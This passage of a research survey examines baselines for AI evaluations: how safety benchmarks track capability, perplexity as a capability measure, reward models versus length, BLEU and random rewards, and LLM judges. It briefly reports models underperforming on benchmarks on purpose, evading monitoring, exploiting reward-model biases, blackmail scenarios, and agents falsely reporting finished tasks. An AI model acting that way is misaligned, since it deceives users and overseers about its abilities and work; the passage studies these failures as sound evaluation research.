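Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a measure of social bias, correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had found that BBQ scores had a correlation of −0.37 with capability on the half of the questions where the text leaves the answer open, and 0.77 on the half where the text supplies it. A better score may therefore reflect only better reading comprehension, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial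 model.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The benchmark's main score, F1, correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, correlated at only 0.16. The same answers can therefore look closely related to capability or almost unrelated to it, depending on the metric used to score them.

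The correlations also depended on which models were in the sample. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 with nine models and 0.16 with 20. An apparent trade-off between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, disappeared in a larger sample, where the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models compared with −0.64 with seven. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

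More capable models were not consistently safer. A combined score on MMLU and GPQA had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. (GPQA, a safety benchmark in the 2024 study, is half of the capability score in this one.)

A larger study by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that safety scores have more than one dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Some of these factors may still correlate with capability, most likely truthfulness, given the 2024 result for TruthfulQA.

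### Predicting safety scores from capability

A researcher can remove the part of a safety score that capability predicts and look at what is left, called the residual. Suppose someone has written a new honesty benchmark and runs it on five models, A to E, whose developers used no special honesty training. With the invented scores below, the best-fitting line is

predicted honesty = 62 + 0.6 × (capability − 140).

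The researcher then tests two more models. F is simply a stronger model, and G's developer used a new method of honesty training.

| Model | Capability | Honesty score | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 130 | 58 | 56 | +2 |
| C | 140 | 59 | 62 | −3 |
| D | 150 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| E | 160 | 75 | 74 | +1 |
| F | 155 | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| G | 135 | 69 | 59 | +10 |

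F has a higher honesty score than G, but F's score is exactly what its capability predicts, so it is not evidence of progress on honesty. G scores 10 points higher than its capability predicts. The line is fitted to only five models, so the 95 percent prediction interval for a model of G's capability extends about 7.6 points on either side of the predicted score. G's residual of 10 falls outside that interval, but a residual of 5 would not have been convincing. The residuals would be much noisier if the benchmark had only 100 questions, because a score near 70 percent would then have a standard error of 4.6 points.

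Capability and honesty rank the first five models identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1. When the correlation is this high, comparing raw scores from different models isn't enough to credit a safety method with progress. But the benchmark can still detect the effect of a safety method, as it does with what G's developer did, so a high correlation alone isn't a reason to discard it.

Testing G with and without the honesty training would be better still, because it keeps most other things equal. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a rule would last, because developers have ignored similar rules once a benchmark became popular. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as RMS calibration error does.

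Wang and colleagues tested whether safety scores measure anything besides capability. They converted the scores to ranks, removed what the combined MMLU and GPQA score predicted, and correlated the residuals. Across 19 models, AgentHarm's residuals had a correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate jailbreak test, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. This is fairly good evidence that AgentHarm measures something general knowledge doesn't explain, namely willingness to help with harmful requests. Both tests score the same sort of behaviour, so the result isn't evidence about other kinds of safety.

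### Capability as a cause of safer behaviour

A safety benchmark may correlate with capability because it is actually a capability test, or because it measures safety correctly and more capable models behave more safely. For example, a model that understands requests better might recognise more of the dangerous ones. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Ren and colleagues allow for the second and conclude that if scaling up models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else.

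That is sensible advice about where to spend research effort, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the absolute level of risk, which a residual does not measure. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 percent of conversations and its predecessor did so in 10 percent, its users are safer, even if capability explains the entire improvement. Conversely, a model might know less about building weapons than equally capable models and still know too much to release.

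The absolute score isn't enough either. A failure can do more harm when the model is more capable, so two models with the same failure rate may pose very different risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 could not.

Testing a wide range of models also makes correlations larger, and Ren and colleagues' sample ran from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. If capability had a correlation of 0.8 with a safety score across such a sample, the same straight-line relationship would give a correlation of about 0.55 among models whose capability varied only half as much. A benchmark can therefore be nearly redundant for comparing weak models with strong ones but still useful to a customer choosing between several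 leading models.

### Which capability score to use

Ren and colleagues' capability score depends on 12 tests that are now easy for leading models. A current alternative, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines many benchmarks on a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the record at 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

A single index hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software engineering (167). With the slope in the invented example, using the mathematics score instead of the software engineering score would raise Astra's predicted honesty by 3.6 points. For a safety benchmark that involves writing code, the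 software engineering score is probably the fairer baseline.

Errors in the index also affect the residuals. If 10 percent of the variance in the capability scores were noise, the slope in the example would shrink from 0.6 to 0.54, and a model at 160 would appear 1.2 points more honest than it should. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a new statistical method that gives the index better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show which model is better but not by how much. If so, fitting a straight line to index scores has no firm basis, and it is safer to use ranks, as Wang and colleagues did.

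OpenAI's leaders have suggested a different yardstick, perplexity, for a related purpose. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text with N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log p_i).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers minimise in the first and longest stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that companies use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam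 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported common limits.

Perplexity can be measured without exam questions, and it has continued to improve as models have saturated many benchmarks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's data on 13 models that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

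Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis, on its own, for a limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

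| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

These figures are a serious problem for perplexity as a baseline. Since GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, a researcher using loss would predict the same safety score for both. If safety scores rose by 0.6 points per point of capability, as in the invented example, o3 would appear about 13 points safer than predicted, and the whole difference would be due to capability.

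In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how fast this problem grows. Across 19 open models, perplexity and release date together predicted the ECI well (R² = 0.90). Among models with the same perplexity, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. Adding release date to the baseline would correct for this drift, but would also remove any real progress from safety methods over the same period.

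Kaplan also objected that a company could easily manipulate perplexity by changing its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, though subtler tricks might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

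A company that wanted its safety results to look good would also have an incentive to understate its model's capability, because that increases the model's safety residual. This is a risk with any capability score, since a model can also do badly on benchmarks on purpose. Companies also measure perplexity on their own data and in their own units, so it cannot currently serve as a baseline for comparing models from different companies.

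*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that even correctly reported perplexity can rank models differently from accuracy. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 60 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time, while another is 99 percent confident and right 80 percent of the time. The second is more accurate but has worse perplexity, 2.53 compared with 1.88, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes.

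Kaplan suggests tracking finished models' general capability (with a measure such as the ECI), their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A score for the finished model is also the better baseline for judging safety benchmarks, because people run those benchmarks on finished models. Perplexity could still help a company compare its own models before reinforcement learning. Since no capability score is clearly right, researchers should calculate the residuals with at least two. If a model looks safer than expected with one score and less safe than expected with the other, its safety result is too uncertain to advertise as progress.

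## Comparing reward models with length, word overlap and random rewards

Developers use a reward model's scores to train other models, so researchers can compare it with a baseline in two ways. In an agreement test, they take held-out pairs of answers for which people have marked a preference and count how often each method gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. In a replacement test, they train one model with the reward model and another with the baseline, keep everything else the same, and compare the two trained models.

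Results from agreement tests and from training can differ, because an agreement test only counts errors, while a model in training can learn to exploit them. If a program that checks answers to maths questions makes random errors, the model can still learn as long as the program rewards a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, because correct answers still earn more on average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. In one, flipping the rewards for 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers with the trigger word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker. The rate of agreement does not show which kind of error a reward model makes.

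### Length as the only reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran both tests with length as the baseline, using three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, with upvotes as the preferences. RLCD contains chatbot replies that a language model wrote when told to be helpful or unhelpful.

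For each set, they trained a reward model R so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

They then trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. For the replacement test, they swapped the reward model for a formula that looks only at the number of tokens in an answer y:

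reward = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|.

An answer of the target length gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

The table gives the results in percent. The win rates show how often simulated human raters preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Dataset | Agreement: pick the longer answer | Agreement: reward model | Win rate: length reward | Win rate: reward model |
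|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7 | 61.5 | 56 | 58 |
| Stack | 59.6 | 70 | 59 | 58 |
| RLCD | 63.1 | 80 | 64 | 63 |

The reward models clearly did best in the agreement test, although picking the longer answer achieved 44 to 50 percent of their advantage over guessing. That advantage disappeared in the replacement test. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so differences of 1 or 2 points mean little. The experiment also compared each trained model only with the starting model, so equal win rates don't show that the two trained models are equally good.

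A more serious concern is that the simulated raters were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged this and checked for it by sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. The pattern was the same on RLCD, but on Stack, keeping the longest answer did nearly as well as training on length.

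The raters' preference for longer answers therefore cannot explain the whole result. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting stopped the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to reach the target length with more description. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53 and 51 percent. If their explanation is right, a crude reward can lead to real improvements because the model being trained can already write fuller answers.

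### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues also measured what the ordinary training had optimised. They sorted answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. If w_k is the share of all answers in group k, then

non-length gain = Σ_k w_k · (reward after − reward before in group k).

Suppose that 80 percent of answers are short before training and 20 percent are short afterwards. Short answers earn 0 before training and 0.1 afterwards, and long answers earn 1.0 and 1.1. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but the reward for answers of a given length rises by only 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from writing long answers more often, so one-seventh of the gain is not due to length.

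In the real experiments, the non-length share was 2 percent on WebGPT, 53 percent on Stack and 27 percent on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is fragile because training raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens, and few groups contained answers from both models. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the share was 15 percent. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from writing more. The shares are based on the reward model's scores, which may not match what people value.

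The researchers then removed training pairs until longer answers won as often as shorter ones. On WebGPT, the new reward model's agreement fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, which suggests that the original had learned little besides length. On Stack, it fell from 70 to 61.9 percent, but a model trained with the balanced reward wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the model trained with the original reward 57 percent of the time. The Stack preferences contained useful information about qualities other than length, which the original reward model had not learned well.

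### Word overlap with a reference answer

A stronger baseline compares each answer with a good answer to the same prompt. BLEU, a measure that researchers designed for translation, counts how many short sequences of words the two have in common. Let p_n be the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also appear in a reference, c the length of the answer and r the length of the reference. With the usual equal weights,

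BLEU = B · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4),

where B is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. An answer half as long as its reference has its score multiplied by 0.37.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Picking the longer answer agreed with people 65.1 percent of the time. BLEU with five reference answers reached 74.2 percent, and two strong reward models reached 76.7 and 77.6 percent (the paper's introduction gives 75.6 for the second). Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, so each added some value. ROUGE, the overlap measure that produced poor hallucination labels, agreed with people about as well as BLEU did, probably because choosing between two answers to the same prompt needs no fixed threshold.

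For the replacement test, Chang and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks. They included a random reward and a model that simply learned to imitate the references. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Random reward | Imitating references | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
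| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | not given | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Using BLEU as the reward produced 89 percent of the reward model's improvement for the larger Qwen model, but only 61 percent for the smaller one. For Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, and imitation did better than both. Human raters found the answers of BLEU-trained models about as good as those of models trained with a reward model. The random-reward results show that the Qwen models' gains did not come from the training procedure alone. It would have been useful to include a length-only reward in the table, since length explains part of BLEU's agreement with people.

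BLEU can score answers up to 48 times faster than the smaller reward model, but it needs a reference for every training prompt, and its success depends on the quality of those references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72 percent. With one from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 60.9 percent, worse than picking the longer answer. References of the wrong length also lower agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote references 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement was only 69.5 percent.

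BLEU is a simple formula that tied with a large neural network, but it drew much of its knowledge from the references, which came from people or capable language models. The reward model had to judge the answers without seeing the references. Anyone who already has good references can reasonably try BLEU first. Someone who would have to pay for them needs to include that cost, although Chang and colleagues argue that it is usually lower than the cost of collecting human preferences and training a reward model. BLEU did poorly on maths, probably because two correct solutions can have few words in common.

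### Random rewards

A program can check the answers to maths problems, so developers often train models on them without a reward model. The program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with progressively worse ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

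| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

On this model, replacing the reward with a random one would have kept nearly three-quarters of the gain. Anyone who compared a new reward only with the starting model would have credited that reward with the entire gain.

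Random rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's training data cutoff. The other rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the MATH-500 gain to a habit the model already had. In 65 percent of its answers, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output without running the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest. After training with bad rewards, the share with code rose above 90 percent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. An irrelevant prompt raised it by 19.4 points, according to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post from the same project. As baselines,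 these prompts take less compute than training with a random reward, and they produce most of the same gain.

It is harder to explain why a coin toss would strengthen a good habit. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and compares each reward r_i with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

The method makes an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative. With random rewards, A_i averages zero for both right and wrong answers, so the updates should cancel out.

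Shao and colleagues suggested that the effects of random rewards do not cancel out because GRPO limits how far each token's probability can move in one round. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This favours whatever the model was already likely to do. When they removed the limit, performance no longer improved in their main runs, though in further runs without it, performance rose or fell by chance.

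Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubted that the model had improved at all. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8 percent. On a newer set of problems, both models scored zero. On newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, correct rewards still helped, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems before, and that random rewards partly helped it recall them.

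The reported starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had under-reported them, and some of the trained models did worse than a properly tested starting model. Wu and colleagues similarly found that much of Qwen's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the official chat template, the standard text placed around each question.

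But memorised problems and bad templates don't explain every case. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They calculated that the limit on probability changes has too weak an effect for the model to learn anything useful from it, though it makes the model's answers less varied. In their account, an accurate model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them and training does less damage.

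In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo model on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more selective data. With one set of answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With the other set, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Both versions were trained on the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so that number cannot explain the difference in their gains.

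Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. They conclude that the effect depends on what the model can nearly do already and whether the prompt brings it out. The highest figures come from the best of many runs and average gains are much smaller, but the difference between the two conditions is large.

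Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, treat the question as open. The explanations are partly compatible. Memorised problems and a poor starting prompt probably account for much of the 21.4 points, but Mao and colleagues' results on newly generated problems need another explanation. Whichever explanation is right, a replacement test should include a random reward, a well-prompted starting model and models from more than one family, and its test problems should be newer than the models.

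### Length and style against newer reward models

Newer reward models depend less on length than Singhal and colleagues' models from 2023. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model from 2025, to choose the best of five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest answer for 30.8 percent of the prompts, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Its scores had a correlation of 0.31 with length, compared with between 0.55 and 0.72 for Singhal and colleagues' three models. The prompts and answers were different, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

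Style can influence a reward model even when length has less effect. RM-Bench tests this by pairing correct and incorrect answers in three ways. The correct answer is more detailed and heavily formatted in the easy pairs, the styles match in the normal pairs, and the incorrect answer has the richer style in the hard pairs. A rule that always picks the richer style would score close to 100 percent on the easy pairs, 50 percent on the normal ones and zero on the hard ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that most earlier reward models had large gaps between the three conditions. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an uncorrected reward model scored 87.6 percent on easy pairs, 70.0 on normal and 42.0 on hard. It had clearly learned something besides style, since it beat chance when the styles matched, but it scored below chance on the hard pairs, so style often outweighed correctness.

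Simple features can also improve a reward model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that a model reading only the text agreed with human preferences on 72 percent of pairs. Adding length raised this to 75 percent, and adding all the study's simple features raised it to 83 percent. The models included fairly small, old ones, such as a version of GPT-2, so the gain might be smaller for a current reward model. The combination is still worth testing, because even a large model may not fully use information that a program can count.

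For mathematics, a more complex evaluator can be worth using. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models that output only a score with language models that write out a judgement. On long maths answers, most of the score-only models were right about 70 percent of the time, while the models that write judgements were right more than 90 percent of the time. The paper attributes this gap to the score-only models being able to use only statistical features of the text. Training a word-count classifier on the same pairs would test this explanation directly, and the explanation would be much more convincing if the classifier also reached 70 percent.

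These results all measure agreement. No one seems to have published a test that trains with a length-only reward in place of a reward model from 2026, so we don't know whether the two would still tie, as they did in 2023. The agreement results suggest that a modern reward model would win, but Singhal and colleagues' reward models also won on agreement and then tied with the length-only reward in training.

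### Removing length from a win rate

Researchers can also estimate what an evaluator's verdict would have been if length had not affected it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. The judge tended to pick longer answers, which made the benchmark easy to manipulate. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9 percent of comparisons when prompted to be concise and 64.3 percent when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

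Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model m, opponent b and instruction x, the probability that m wins is

logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ),

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The first term is the general difference in quality between the models. In the second, d is how much longer m's answer is, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so going from long to extremely long has little further effect. The third term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the opponent.

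After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Suppose two models are equally good, the length coefficient φ is 1, and the first model's answers are one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the judge prefers the first model 68 percent of the time, but the estimate without the length term is 50 percent.

With this correction, the same GPT-4 model's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent across the different instructions. An older GPT-4, which wrote short answers, went from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and rose 20 places in the ranking. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this increase could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters may also like long answers, so the closer match with their votes suggests that the judge had given length more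 weight than they do.

A developer could manipulate the correction by cutting answers short wherever the model does badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues made this harder by adding a small penalty on the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes a loss to the model's quality first.

### When length is a real merit

Longer answers may often be better because they explain more. If so, doing no better than a length baseline is weaker evidence against a reward model, and removing length from a score also removes part of what people want. The regression cannot settle this because it estimates how the judge's preference changes with length without separating useful detail from padding.

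Human preferences are only a partial guide to the quality of an explanation. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,819 participants compared 18,891 pairs of explanations of whether a person or an AI had written a text. They preferred the longer explanation 49.7 percent of the time when the two were of similar length, and 58.7 percent of the time when they differed by more than 50 words. On texts that an AI had written, participants preferred an explanation pointing to AI over one pointing to a human author only 50.8 percent of the time. Length affected their choices more than whether an explanation pointed to the right answer, so in this case at least, the preference for length was not a sign of better judgement. A reward model that learned this preference would score well on agreement with participants without helping people decide who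 had written a text.

Crudely removing the effect of length from a reward model's scores can do as much harm as leaving it in. *Patterning in Practice* also tested a correction based on length alone. The reward model's score on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 42.0 to 72.0 percent, but its score on the easy pairs fell from 87.6 to 46.3 percent. The model had switched from favouring the richer style to favouring the plainer one. Its average on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, dropped by 9.4 points. The paper's more elaborate method lowered that average by only 1.5 points and raised the hard-pair score to 54.3 percent. The complex method beat the simple baseline by a wide margin here, though the length correction was run only once.

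Even a well-measured correction for length may introduce other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge with open-ended answers. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

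Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift in what the model optimises. Several superficial features raise the reward, including length and a confident tone. When longer answers no longer score higher, the model can still raise its reward by sounding sure of itself. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, since a model that has to save tokens will drop caveats and intermediate steps first. Either way, someone who checked only answer length would have judged the correction a success.

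They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can be used to distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers real quality, because the correction is fitted to remove any dependence on length in that set. Training then produces new answers, in which the features may be related differently. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend optimising at least two different models against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness together with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

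## Comparing language-model judges with a plain prompt and a word-count classifier

A language-model judge needs only a prompt and no training of its own. It has two natural baselines. One is a plainer prompt to the same model, which tests whether an elaborate grading procedure improves on a simple one. The other is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, which tests whether the task needs a language model.

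### One rubric in one prompt

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested plain prompts by comparing five ways of making a language model grade open-ended answers. The non-profit research organisation RAND published it in April 2026.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | The model gets the rubric, the question and the answer in one prompt and returns a grade |
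| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric, adding a persona for the grader, decision rules and examples |
| List of items | The model checks each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the points |
| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and a program fits a weight to each |
| DSPy optimisation | A software tool called DSPy searches for the prompt wording with the smallest grading error |

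The last two methods need examples to tune on. The researchers used synthetic ones, which one language model wrote and another checked.

Experts had already graded the items in all four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school essays (235 in this study), HarmBench has 596 replies to harmful requests, BioTAQ has 48 answers to biology questions, and TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The language-model judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The table shows their average error, which is the distance between a model's grade and the experts' grade as a percentage of the grading scale.

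| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Criteria decomposition | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 12.9 | 13.5 | not tested | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| HarmBench | 11.9 | 45.4 | not tested | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| BioTAQ | 16.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | not tested | 21.5 |
| TwistDNA | 5.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | not tested | 19.0 |

RAND's summary reports that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure compares models given the same rubric rather than different grading methods. On HarmBench, it is the gap between the five models and Prometheus, an older open model fine-tuned for grading. On TwistDNA, it is the gap between the better models and the small GPT-4.1 nano.

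The evidence against the complex methods is in the table, where the single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and tied for lowest in one more. Its lead over metaprompting on essays is too small to mean much, but its lead on HarmBench is large.

Some of the complex methods probably performed poorly because their prompts were broken. After DSPy optimisation, four different models had the same error on TwistDNA, 18.8 percent. With metaprompting, four models had errors of 43.6 or 43.7 percent on HarmBench. Different models rarely make errors of the same size, so these prompts may have caused them to give nearly every answer the same grade. A baseline that gave every answer the same grade would have exposed this problem. The results are good evidence that tuning on synthetic examples is risky, but weaker evidence against prompt optimisation in general.

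Itemised lists helped the three smaller models on BioTAQ, where each question has its own checklist of 1 to 22 items. Checking the items separately lowered the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26.3 to 15.5 percent, of GPT-4o mini from 17.5 to 14.8, and of GPT-4.1 mini from 15.2 to 13.6. It raised the errors of the two larger models by 1 to 3 percentage points, and it helped none of the five on TwistDNA. Because there are only 48 answers, Haiku's improvement is the only convincing one. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

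Scoring criteria separately has benefits besides accuracy. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for such grading, argues that separate scoring stops a judge's impression of one quality from affecting its scores for the others. Separate scores also show developers what to fix and let users measure how reliably a judge applies each criterion. RAND measured only the error of the final grade, so its results don't count against these benefits.

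Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, but even that method needs a rubric that experts wrote, and the study left out reasoning models. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges with and without a rubric on texts averaging about 9,000 tokens. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1, adding a rubric raised agreement with experts by 11 to 24 points on one set of research reports but lowered it by 10 to 18 points on the content of scientific surveys. The size of that drop is uncertain because the surveys cover only 41 topics, but adding a rubric clearly doesn't always help. Reference answers helped more consistently when the judge had to decide whether a final answer was correct, raising DeepSeek's accuracy from 60 to 89 percent.

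### Agents that report success when the task failed

Companies also use judges to check whether an AI agent has done its job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared judges with trained classifiers on detecting "false success", where an agent reports that it has finished a task but the records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

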